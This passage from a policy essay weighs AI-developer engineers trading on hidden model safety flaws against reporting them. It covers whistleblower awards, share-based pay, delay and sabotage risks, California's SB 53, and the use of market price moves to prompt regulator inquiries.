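An SEC award could easily make up for the $300,000 loss on the shares. Awards are 10 to 30% of the penalty, so if the engineer were certain to get one, a penalty of $1 million to $3 million would be enough. If the engineer saw only a one in twenty chance of an award, the penalty would have to be $20 million to $60 million. These figures don't account for the loss of a career. If the danger doesn't involve breaking the law, there is no penalty to share, so an award would need another source, such as a fund that developers pay into. An independent body could pay a fixed sum when it confirmed that a report had revealed a serious flaw.

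A developer could also pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares. An engineer with $200,000 of shares would lose $30,000 if a public warning cut the share price by 15%. A smaller shareholding would also do less to discourage staff from betting against the company, so the developer would still need to ban such bets. Alternatively, it could promise to compensate anyone whose confirmed warning lowered the share price, though staff might doubt the promise when they most needed it.

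Anthropic seems aware of the conflict. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's interviewers had asked job candidates how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero. One candidate admitted they would be unhappy and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates can learn what to say, so the question probably does less to protect safety than changing how the company pays them would.

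### Delay, sabotage and secrecy

An engineer who bets before reporting a flaw may leave too little time to fix it. Suppose the release is six weeks away and a fix takes four. If the engineer first spends three weeks buying contracts in small amounts to avoid moving the price, the fix will be finished a week after the release.

Some legal scholars would therefore let whistleblowers trade only if they promptly gave their information to the government. A two-day limit for reporting would do little harm six weeks before a release, but the delay could matter a great deal just before one. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because only the engineer knows when they first became worried.

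An unscrupulous engineer with $100,000 riding on a withdrawal might also leave a test incomplete or write a weak fix. Owning $2 million in shares reduces this risk somewhat, since a withdrawal would cost the engineer $300,000. The temptation would be strongest for a contractor with access to the model and no shares.

Supporters of trading can reply that sabotage is already illegal and that rewards for reporting have the same weakness. Someone entitled to 30% of a penalty may gain by letting a fraud grow before exposing it. That is true, but officials can refuse or reduce an award if the whistleblower caused the problem or waited too long, whereas a contract pays whoever holds it.

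A developer might restrict access to test results whether it fears that employees will report them to regulators or trade on them. But the law can make reporting safer. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a covered employee for a protected report, and a court deciding whether to intervene before a final ruling must consider whether the punishment would deter other staff from reporting.

Whistleblower awards may also reduce insider trading, because colleagues could be paid for reporting anyone who trades on a secret. Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, compared companies where the SEC's program made whistleblowing more likely with companies where it made less difference, to see whether informed trading by insiders fell. If awards deter such trading, as the title indicates, a government that pays for reports should expect to learn less from insiders'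 trades. For safety flaws, getting reports instead of trades is better, because a report can explain what is wrong.

### The two routes side by side

| | Reporting | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Logs and an explanation that others can check | A price, with no reason attached |
| Speed | The same day inside the company; often months at a regulator | Minutes, if a suitable contract exists |
| Anonymity | Good channels hide the name, but the details may give it away | Exchanges increasingly check identity, and blockchain records are permanent |
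| Reward | Nothing under SB 53 or from the EU's tool; 10 to 30% of large penalties from the SEC | Potentially large, but small in a thin market |
| Legal risk | Low if the danger and the recipient fit the law; otherwise a possible breach of contract | Probably illegal for an employee |
| Abuse | False or malicious reports | Manipulation, delay and profit from harm |

Reporting is clearly better than trading for an engineer who has logs and an honest person to send them to. Trading has the most advantage over reporting when every official recipient ignores the warning, as regulators did in the Equity Funding case. Even there, the useful step was Secrist's call to an outsider who could check the story. Under Dirks, an insider can make such a call without committing insider trading.

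Reports to the state also stay largely hidden from the public. A report under SB 53 is exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous totals. A customer may therefore never learn that the engineer complained.

### A price move as a reason to ask questions

Macey concludes that trading and whistleblowing are complements rather than substitutes. They could work together without any employee breaking the law. Outside researchers and short sellers could trade, and an auditor or regulator could question the developer about an unexplained price move.

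Suppose 5 in every 100 new models have a serious hidden flaw, and a sharp price rise occurs for 40% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. That would produce about 11.5 alerts, only 2 of them for flawed models. Blocking a release after every alert would be absurd, but a $50,000 inquiry might be worthwhile. The regulator would spend about $575,000 and, if each inquiry worked, would find 2 of the 5 flaws. Finding the other 3 would depend on somebody reporting them.

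An auditor should ask specific questions, such as whether any employee has an unresolved concern about the model's monitoring, and could request the logs of every failed test since the price began to rise. The answers should stay confidential unless they reveal a danger. Otherwise, a competitor could spend a few thousand dollars on contracts and generate headlines about an investigation.

An inquiry could also strengthen the engineer's legal position. A developer that keeps quiet about a flaw may not be breaking the law, but SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the flaw is serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk and the developer tells the auditor that no such problem exists, the engineer can report an illegal statement as well as a dangerous model.
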